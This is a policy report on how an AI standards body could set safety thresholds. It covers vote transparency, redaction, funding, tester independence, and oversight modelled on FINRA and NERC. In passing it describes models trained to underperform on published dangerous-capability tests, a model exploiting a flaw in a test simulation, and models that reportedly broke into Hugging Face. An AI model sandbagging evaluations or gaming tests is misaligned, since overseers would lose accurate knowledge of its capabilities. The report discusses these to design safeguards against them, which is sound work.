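| Her vote and, later, whether she was right | 46% on average | 35% on average |

If observers see only how a member of the body votes, she looks more able when she calls a model harmless, because most models are harmless and able experts say so more often than less able ones. She does better by voting honestly if observers later find out whether she was right.

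Prat found that openness about decisions and openness about consequences work best together. The body should therefore keep updating the record after a vote with the results of later tests and any crimes committed using a model that passed. The record will still favour lenient members somewhat, because a model kept off the market can't cause the harm that would prove the strict members right. The body should therefore retest some of the models it stopped.

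### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Most members believed that staff erased the tapes and kept no other copy. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts still existed. He had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

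Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used this surprise to test how publicity changes a committee's discussions. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after, following the 19 members who served at the time. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used an algorithm to sort the vocabulary into 40 topics.

They also separated two parts of each meeting. Members spent weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy, but in the discussion of interest rates they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal on the spot.

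The economy also changed over those eight years, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, so a simple comparison could mislead. Hansen and colleagues therefore checked whether newcomers changed more than experienced members. Newcomers have more reason to impress outsiders, who don't yet know their ability. In the table, "newcomers' extra change" means the difference in change between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the committee's earlier average.

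| Measure | Economy: average change | Economy: newcomers' extra change | Interest rates: average change | Interest rates: newcomers' extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |

Members came better prepared and debated less. Newcomers quoted more data and raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. When discussing interest rates, they asked fewer questions, stuck to fewer topics and became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. The last result is the least secure, because it lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics instead of 40. They also repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990 and found none of these effects.

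Hansen and colleagues tested whether the better preparation outweighed the conformity by measuring how well each member's choice of topics predicted what colleagues talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as strong as the loss from conformity. They did not claim that interest rate decisions improved, and their measure would also count topics that colleagues picked up because they were fashionable.

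Members changed their behaviour because their words would be published, even though nobody outside would read them for five years. An AI standards body could therefore publish transcripts of its discussions after a delay and still encourage members to prepare.

The Bank of England decided to publish part of its interest rate committee's discussions. Members debate freely on one day and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the next. In 2015 the bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first.

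The same arrangement would be riskier for a body with company members, who could use a private debate to agree on a pass mark among themselves. The body could exclude them from the private part, or keep a sealed recording that investigators could open. It could also publish, without names, the pass marks that members wrote down before the discussion. If those marks varied widely and everyone then voted for the same one, readers would know that the discussion had either persuaded members or pressured them into giving in.

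### Named votes or secret ballots

Other research on open voting also has mixed results. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which openness made groups worse at pooling what their members knew, both in discussion and in voting. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma) finds that public votes lead to better decisions when members are strongly biased, and secret votes when they aren't.

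Whether votes should be public also depends on how much criticism members expect. In a model by Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019), members fear that observers with a stake in the decision will blame them for votes those observers dislike. Some fear improves the group's decision, so organisations may want public votes when members worry too little about blame and secret votes when they worry too much. Public votes are especially useful if members are very biased.

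A board that includes developers' employees has members with strong biases, which is a reason to publish how each member voted. But this also lets a company check whether a member it bribed voted as agreed. A secret ballot makes that harder only if the body also hides the count, because a published result of 12 to 0 reveals how everyone voted.

Publishing the names later would not help much either, since a company that promises a member a job after her term can wait. For a small board, named votes are probably still the better choice. A secret ballot would keep the public from seeing that a member repeatedly votes in one company's favor, while the company might still learn how she voted through private conversations. The rules on later jobs and consulting would have to deal with the bribes.

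The body should also publish members' reasons with their names. A member can vote with the majority to avoid attention, but it is harder to write a convincing explanation for a threshold she believes is wrong. Publication could make a strict member a target. If her employer receives money from developers, or if developers campaign against her, a published dissent may harm her more than publication harms a member who sides with the companies. A fixed single term would at least prevent developers from blocking her reappointment.

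### The drafting of Europe's AI code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to help developers comply with the AI Act, shows what readers can and cannot learn from published drafts. After an open call, the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write it. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). Four working groups then discussed successive drafts.

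The law gave developers a special role. Article 56 of the Act, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, allows the EU's AI Office to invite them to help draw up codes, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Developers attended the general meetings and, from 23 October, separate workshops with the chairs. Participants in those workshops could repeat what they heard but not who had said it. The European Commission promised summary minutes to everyone in the wider group.

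Those minutes did not reach the other participants, according to sources quoted in *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the organisations on a reported list of workshop invitees. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online platform and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups had a workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were possible.

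The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of separate workshops. The Commission could more easily have argued that the people who must follow a code should be able to explain what is practicable.

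Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. Both complaints had merit, because developers were a small share of the participants but had more direct access to the drafters.

The published drafts allowed outsiders to see the code become weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory describes several changes between the second and third drafts.

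| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that developers must check for | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Copyright in datasets from other companies | Developers investigate the copyright status | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Forbidden | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

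The drafts did not show who had asked for these changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found part of the answer in confidential papers, in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for discrimination to become an optional risk. The two groups took the matching words as evidence of coordination, which is plausible, but both companies may instead have copied a trade association's text.

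It is also uncertain whether the lobbying caused the change. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters' explanation was that developers can't foresee many of the uses of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for human rights violations. If the body had published every comment with a reply, readers could have compared this explanation with the companies' arguments.

 

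Publishing the drafts did give critics time to respond before the text was final. 5Rights Foundation's open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that the third draft had made measures against child sexual abuse material and violations of fundamental rights voluntary. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the original deadline. It still left fundamental rights off the list of risks every developer must assess, but Gilbert + Tobin notes that developers must also draw up their own list of other possible systemic risks. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups still found the code too restrictive, while civil society groups thought the drafters had deferred too much to the companies.

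Late changes are harder for outsiders to contest. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, claimed in June 2025 that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the code's latest text. A standards body could prevent this by giving everyone each draft at the same time and reopening comments whenever it substantially changes the last public draft.

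The consultants who supported the drafting also had ties to developers. One of them, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while already working for the AI Office. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about the consultants' interests. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, cautioned that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Insiders told the two groups that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. If a body publishes the original comments, anyone can check whether a summary left out inconvenient ones.

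### Tests that developers can train against

A body can't publish everything, because developers can train their models on published tests. A developer wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so it could train a model to fail or refuse the published tasks while leaving the underlying ability almost intact.

To guard against models being trained to do badly on published tasks, the body can publish some tasks and keep others secret. Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 published hacking tasks but 30 of 50 secret ones of similar difficulty. The gap is far too large to be luck and suggests this kind of training. The body should publish both scores and judge the model by its score on the secret tasks.

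If the tasks are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they are hard enough or whether the body changed the scoring after seeing the results. To help outsiders check the scoring, the body can publish a digital fingerprint before the test, which is a short code computed from the full text of the tasks, the scoring rule and the pass mark. When the body later retires the tasks and publishes the full text, anyone can compute the code again, and even a small change to the text would produce a different one. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the test was good, so the body should also let a few outside experts inspect the tasks in confidence before it uses them.

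### Dangerous results and tiered disclosure

Some results could help criminals. A full record of a successful cyberattack test might reveal an unknown flaw in widely used software, and the record of a biological test might contain a missing step towards a weapon. But the public rarely needs such details to judge a threshold. Readers can learn a lot about a model from the fact that it completed three attacks in ten attempts, without learning how to carry one out. Tiered disclosure gives different people access to different parts of the record, and the table shows one way to do it.

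| Who can see it | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Pass marks, reasons, votes, dissents and each model's score | With the decision |
| Everyone | Retired test tasks without dangerous content, and transcripts of the body's discussions | When the body replaces the tasks, and after two years for the transcripts |
| Approved outside experts | Secret tasks and full records of the model's attempts | On request, under a confidentiality agreement |
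| Government security staff and the makers of flawed software | Flaws that nobody has fixed, and steps towards a weapon | Immediately |

Even publishing a score without further details can carry some risk, because criminals can use it to choose which model to try. If the model isn't on the market, the body can publish the score immediately. If it is, the body might wait a few weeks while the developer adds safeguards. Every delay needs a fixed end date, or a company can keep asking for extensions. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be too long for test results, because the model and its threshold would be obsolete by then.

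### Who checks the redactions

Companies may describe embarrassing information as dangerous or commercially sensitive. The body should therefore label every redaction with its length, the reason for it, who requested it and when it expires. It should also state whether any conclusion depends on the redacted text. If the body says a model is below the threshold but redacts the number of attempts, readers should treat the conclusion as unverified.

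Someone also has to read the hidden passages. The social media platform X had published a censored version of a report on its compliance with EU digital rules, and the Commission refused to disclose the report, relying on a general presumption against disclosure. The European Ombudsman recommended that the Commission reconsider, but it did not follow her recommendations. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that she closed the inquiry with a finding of maladministration. The censored passages stayed hidden.

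A checker for AI test results would therefore need the power to order publication. The developer would be a poor checker, and so would the standards body, which may want to hide its own mistakes. A government security agency can recognise dangerous details, but it gains little from openness and may hide too much. A judge or ombudsman is more independent but may not know whether a paragraph about a virus would help anyone make a weapon.

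The body could appoint a reviewer from outside the industry, with security clearance and technical advisers, who must justify each redaction she allows. The security agency would advise her but could not overrule her. Companies and the agency should be able to appeal to a court before she releases a passage, because nobody can take back instructions for an attack once they are public.

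## Who pays, who works there and what they can test

A standards body can have unaffiliated members, a sensible quota and a full public record, and still depend on the developers. It may need their money to pay its staff, its staff may hope to work for the developers one day, and it can test only the models they hand over.

### One decision, three pressures

Suppose a body is choosing between two pass marks for the British cyberattack test, "any completed attack" and "half of attempts completed". To see what each mark would mean, its staff test a developer's newest model before release. With the safeguards off and enough computing power, the model would complete six attacks in ten attempts. The table shows how the board could end up with a lower number.

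| Pressure | What happens | Completed attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Staff test the full model | 6 of 10 |
| Access | The developer supplies only the public version, whose safeguards stop three attacks | 3 of 10 |
| Budget | The body relies on free computing credits from the developer, which run out during another attack | 2 of 10 |
| Staff | In one attempt the model exploits a flaw in the simulation, and a tester who hopes to work for the developer scores it as a failure | 1 of 10 |

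The board sees one success in ten attempts, decides it was probably a fluke, and chooses "half of attempts" as the threshold. Every member may be independent and vote honestly. The staff haven't lied either, because each of their choices has a reasonable defence: most customers will only ever use the public version, computing is expensive, and METR's standard rule also counts cheating as failure.

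Money can also influence the threshold more directly. If the developers' yearly contribution comes up for renewal a month after the vote, the body's director has a reason to recommend the threshold the developers prefer.

### Ways to pay

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain that the organisations assessing AI models get their money from a mix of philanthropy and AI companies. They argue that a fee that doesn't depend on the result is not enough, because the assessor may still want the next contract. Many of the paper's contributors work for such organisations, which would gain from more demand for audits.

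Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of its yearly fees. An AI assessor could hardly stay below that limit. If it divided its work equally among five developers, each would supply 20 per cent of its fees.

| Source of money | Who can cut it | Main weakness for a body that sets thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The developer under test | A strict body loses customers |
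| Compulsory levy | The legislature or agency that sets the rate | Developers can lobby for a lower rate |
| Pooled fund with random assignment | The contributors, if they pay voluntarily | No developer can choose its assessor, but all of them may want a lax threshold |
| Public money | The government | Ministers may want their country's AI companies to succeed |
| Philanthropy | The donors | The money can stop suddenly, and donors may own AI shares |

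The usual plan is still for AI companies to hire their auditors directly. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the White House said in December 2026 that six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, had promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors they select. That slightly overstates the problem, since government institutes also test some models, but those institutes rely on the companies' cooperation.

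*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Each leading developer would pay, for instance, 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a payment estimated in the paper at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

Their formula would be better suited to a body that only runs tests than to one that sets thresholds. If a strict threshold slowed the industry and a company cut its capital spending from $100 billion to $80 billion, its contribution to the body would fall from $50 million to $40 million. A fixed sum, agreed for five years and adjusted for inflation, would keep the body from losing income by being strict.

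Public funding keeps a body independent of the developers but ties it to a government. The American government's testing centre, now called CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the centre might soften its findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring it more money.

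Britain promised its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million in October, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). (The article prints euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds.) In the same announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in AI model credits for a separate biosecurity lab. Credits on that scale may be very useful for research, but a publicly funded body that needed them to test the donors' models would still depend on the companies.

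Insurers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues like this idea because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But if an insurer's policy covers damage only up to $1 billion, it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster does $2 billion or $200 billion of damage, because it pays $1 billion either way.

A levy fixed by law for several years looks like the safest way to fund a body that sets thresholds. The developers would still supply the money, but none could threaten to withhold it before a vote.

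### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects assessors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute must file a yearly audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

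Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state regulator in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
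- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

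About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a reading exceeded ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent, so a plant slightly above the limit ran little risk of either penalty from an honest report.

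More frequent inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by Duflo and colleagues to a funder, describes a parallel experiment that raised inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. They could not tell how much each of its four parts contributed, because they introduced all four together. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the people who repeated the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

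### From measuring pollution to choosing a limit

The Gujarat system would suit AI model testing. A body could assign testers at random, pay them a flat fee and have another team repeat a fifth of their tests. In the cyberattack example, the second team might notice that the safeguards were on or that the credits had run out.

It would help less with the choice of a pass mark. A second measurement could show whether the auditors in Gujarat were right, because they compared pollution with a limit that somebody else had set. There is no such check on whether "any completed attack" is a better mark than "half of attempts", so a body can't pay its members a bonus for accuracy. At most, it could ask them to predict how often criminals will succeed with a model that passes, and publish how accurate those predictions turn out to be.

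Random assignment also works best when there are many companies. A Gujarat auditor could annoy one plant's owner and still find work at hundreds of other plants, but an AI assessor will meet the same few developers every year. Random assignment can't help at all with a general threshold, because the threshold affects every developer.

The money came from a pool the researchers had raised for the study, not from the plants. The trial is therefore good evidence for separating auditors from the companies they examine, but it does not show whether a fund works when the industry finances it and can stop paying.

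### Splitting the work in three

In a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and colleagues proposed dividing the work according to who funds it. Shortly before, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for an industry-funded standards body.

Specifications would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies could not fund the people who write them. The companies could pay for shared testing infrastructure, such as common software, through an engineering organisation like MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

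This would protect the most sensitive decision. If the companies stopped paying, the software might get worse, but the people who set the thresholds would keep their jobs.

Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source for the neutral money. A specifications team with 30 experts at $500,000 each, including overheads, and $5 million for computing would need $20 million a year. That is twice the American testing centre's budget, but less than a quarter of the £66 million a year that Brundage and colleagues report for the AI Security Institute. A government could easily afford it, and a foundation probably could too, though perhaps not for decades.

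Computing may cost less than expected. If each attempt used the British test's limit of 100 million tokens, at an assumed price of $20 per million, ten attempts would cost $20,000 and 100 would cost $200,000. The extra attempts would make the result much more reliable, cutting the chance that a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent reaches the "half of attempts" mark by luck from about 15 per cent to far below 1 in 10,000.

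Finding qualified staff is the harder constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialised outside organisations on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Three separate institutions would compete for them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the companies lend engineers to build the infrastructure. This would ease the shortage but give those engineers some influence over the results, because testing software can determine how many tokens a model gets, when an attempt ends and what counts as success. The specification should fix these settings, and independent programmers should inspect the code.

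### What the body has to see

To find the pass mark that separates dangerous models from safer ones, a body needs results from several models on either side of it. If it sees only released models, it will miss the most capable ones, including any that a developer held back because they looked dangerous. It also needs the unredacted results of the developer's own tests, to learn whether the model did better in those tests and why.

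Testing a model without safeguards shows what a criminal could do after stealing it or getting around its protections. Turning off the filters that block dangerous requests may not remove all the safeguards, because the developer may also have trained the model to refuse. The body then needs to test the same model with its safeguards on to see how much they help.

Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

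| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and written reasoning, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, versions without any safeguards, samples of training records, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
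| 3, high | Several years | Every model, the training data, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see. At level 2, they check that the model they tested is the one customers use. At level 3, they can uncover most concealment, and someone other than the company must pay them. At level 4, they aim to detect deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was already achievable. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all advanced developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

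The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings but don't specify which findings should stop a release. Level 2 looks like the sensible minimum for setting a pass mark, because level 1 does not guarantee auditors a version of the model without safeguards. Auditing six developers once each at level 2 would cost at least $6 million.

Some developers have since given evaluators more access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, these evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Such access was very rare in January. But OpenAI acted under political pressure after its models broke into Hugging Face, and a company that grants access by agreement can offer less in its next agreement.

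### How companies limit access

The developers prefer to keep this discretion. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that developers decide when to bring in outside assessors, and how deeply to involve them, based on how useful they expect this to be. It said that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and that a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". The companies have a real security concern, since anyone who stole such a model could use it without restriction. Assessors can reduce the risk by working at the company's offices or on monitored devices, as merger advisers do with confidential records.

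Contracts can also restrict what assessors publish, as METR's did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Brundage and colleagues describe other limits that are harder for outsiders to notice.

- Assessors rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days.
- The company may cap how many requests they can send, which reduces the number of attempts.
- It may update the model during the test, so that earlier results no longer apply.
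- When its servers are busy, it may switch to a weaker version without telling them.
- Assessors who publish an unwelcome finding may fear losing access to the next model.

A rule about timing would stop some of this. Suppose a body has 30 days to test each model. If the developer delivers the version without safeguards on day 24, the staff have six days left for the most important work. The 30 days should start only when the body has everything it asked for, and restart if the developer changes the model.

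Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement in which a developer commits to both funding and access for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. This helps until the agreement comes up for renewal. The developer could then threaten to end both at once, so a legal right to access would be stronger.

The body also needs a way to respond when a company refuses to cooperate. When a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. A standards body could similarly treat an untested model as above the threshold. This would give the developer a reason to cooperate, provided that someone can stop the model's release.

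### Who writes the held-out tests

Developers can't train models on test tasks that the body keeps secret. Running its own tests also gives the body independent evidence, so it can check a developer's claim that its model can't complete an attack. The committee that set limits for workplace chemicals often had only the manufacturers' studies to rely on.

Current employees of developers shouldn't write these tests, since they could tell colleagues what is in them. They could still contribute to the published tasks. Government laboratories are the natural choice to write tests on weapons, and university researchers and security specialists without company ties could write many of the others. If each author sees only a few tasks, one leak won't compromise the whole test.

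Canada's AI safety institute also favours withholding sensitive test material, according to the AI Security Institute. But running a secret test may reveal it to the developer, who can record every task if the model runs on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often won't promise not to train on such material. The safest method is to run the model on protected hardware that hides the tasks from the developer and the model's inner workings from the testers. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

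Until that works for large models, the body should retire tasks after using them. If it tests eight models a year with 25 new tasks each, it needs 200 tasks a year. If an expert needs 40 hours to write a task and two others spend 20 hours each checking its difficulty, the 200 tasks take 16,000 hours, or the full-time work of nine or ten people. That is affordable, although experts on biological weapons may be hard to find at any price.

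Even with held-out tests, the body would need a right to see the developer's records. The tests can show whether a model is able to help an attacker, but only the records show how often people try to misuse the developer's models and how often the safeguards stop them.

### The next job

Rules for voting members don't cover the people who run the tests and write the drafts. A developer may be keener to hire a tester than a board member, and testers make many small decisions that nobody outside the team notices. Government staff and advisers face similar temptations. Matt Clifford, formerly the British prime minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. His move shows colleagues that such jobs exist, though it isn't evidence that he favoured the company while in government.

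Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between testing bodies and developers. A body could bar testers from joining any developer whose model they had assessed in the past year, and require them to report job talks as soon as the talks begin. An unpaid ban would discourage good people from applying. If ten testers left each year and the body paid each of them $300,000 to wait 12 months, it would spend $3 million a year. In California, a law would have to impose the ban on a private body's testers, because the state generally voids contract clauses that keep people from taking another job.

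Another problem is that many people who come from developers own shares in private companies. Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually can't sell these shares for some time. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. They acknowledge that the lead could end up in charge in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work, and suggest making the lead sign the findings.

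A body can also reduce the number of decisions that a tester's hope of a future job could influence. Two people could score each attempt separately, without knowing which developer built the model. In the cyberattack example, the tester who hoped for a job would not know whose model had exploited the flaw, and a colleague would also have to agree that the attempt had failed.

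## Government oversight of an industry-run standards body

Honest testers and secure funding won't produce strict thresholds if the regulated companies control the body's decisions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless plan to found an industry-run self-regulatory organisation, because they have the experts and can act faster than a legislature. In some older industries, a government agency supervises such a body by approving its rules. This supervision helps only if the companies expect the agency to act when the rules are too weak.

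### Why an industry body chooses light enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a market in which brokers know how a customer's investment turned out but the customer doesn't. The brokers' own organisation decides how often to investigate them for fraud. It investigates less often than customers would like, even though the brokers compete with one another.

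For example, suppose an investment returns £100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. After a good year, a dishonest broker can report a bad one and keep the £100, unless an investigator checks the report and takes the money back. If investigators check 60 per cent of these reports, a lying broker keeps £40 on average. A broker whose fee is smaller than that would do better by lying, so customers have to let brokers keep at least £40 in a good year. A rival can't win customers by offering to work for £20, because they would expect him to cheat. Competition therefore can't remove the extra income that light enforcement gives every broker.

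Suppose customers take their money elsewhere if their average return falls below £30. When investigators check 60 per cent of the reports, customers get £60 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, or £30 on average, so the brokers' organisation has no reason to check more. But if the government could take over and check every report, at a cost of £10 per customer, customers would be left with £40 on average. The organisation can keep the government out by checking 80 per cent of the reports, which gives customers the same £40.

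| Who decides | Reports checked | Broker's fee in a good year | Customer's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100% | £0 | £50 |
| Brokers, with no threat from the government | 60% | £40 | £30 |
| Brokers, if the government could take over at a cost of £10 | 80% | £20 | £40 |
| Brokers, if the government could take over at a cost of £5 | 90% | £10 | £45 |

(The example ignores the cost of the industry's own checks.)

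In DeMarzo and colleagues' full model, too, the threat of government enforcement makes the industry body stricter, but only by enough to keep the government out. The government may never have to investigate anyone. In the example, a cheaper government regulator is a stronger threat, so a capable public testing team could lead an AI industry body to tighten its thresholds even if the team tested few models.

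Some of the model's assumptions fit brokers better than AI developers. In the model, customers know how light the enforcement is and can leave, which gives the brokers' organisation a reason to check at least some reports. But a hospital that criminals attack using AI may never have been a customer of the AI's developer, so it can't take its business elsewhere. Without government pressure, an AI standards body could therefore be even laxer than the brokers' organisation.

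The threat of government restrictions also has to depend on how strict the industry's standards are. If a government never acts, or restricts models regardless of those standards, the companies gain nothing from choosing stricter ones.

### FINRA and its overseer

The AI companies have taken FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, as their model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and monitors the markets for manipulation. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join, so they can't avoid a strict rule by leaving.

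Industry governors are a minority on FINRA's board. Member firms elect seven of them, and small firms choose three of those seven, which stops the largest firms from taking every industry seat.

The SEC, the government's financial markets regulator, has wide powers over FINRA under the Securities Exchange Act. FINRA must file its proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether they are consistent with the Act. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, hear appeals against its penalties and remove its directors for misconduct.

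A contested rule can take up to 240 days to get through this process, which would be slow for AI. But some FINRA filings, such as changes to fees, take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI standards body could use this faster route to tighten a threshold, and wait for the government's approval before loosening one.

FINRA's record under this supervision is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.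 SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it may lean towards strictness, but it based its count on public records that others can check.

A second layer of oversight adds little when both layers overlook the same evidence. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff since 1992 but had never uncovered his fraud, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. FINRA, which regulated Madoff's brokerage, also missed it.

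Courts may also limit what a private body can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private organisation probably couldn't use such a power without government supervision. If Congress let a private body keep AI models off the market, it would probably have to provide for a similar review.

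### How the electricity industry writes its standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes rules to prevent blackouts. The rules were still voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later, Congress provided for compulsory standards and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, in charge of approving them. A company that breaks a standard can be fined more than $1 million a day.

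Experts, mostly from the industry, draft each standard, and a larger group then votes on it. NERC divides the voters into ten categories, including power station owners, large customers and government regulators. At least three quarters of the voters must take part, and the standard needs two thirds of the vote, weighted by category. Categories with fewer than ten voters get less weight.

An AI body could use the same method, as in this invented ballot on a stricter threshold.

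| Category | Voters | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Business customers | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Independent researchers | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Public-interest groups | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Only 29 of the 62 voters, or 47 per cent, support the threshold, but it passes because average support across the four categories is 69 per cent. The developers could not have stopped it by sending another 100 employees to vote. But at NERC, companies that own parts of the grid or trade in electricity fill about half of the categories, which is enough to block a standard if they agree.

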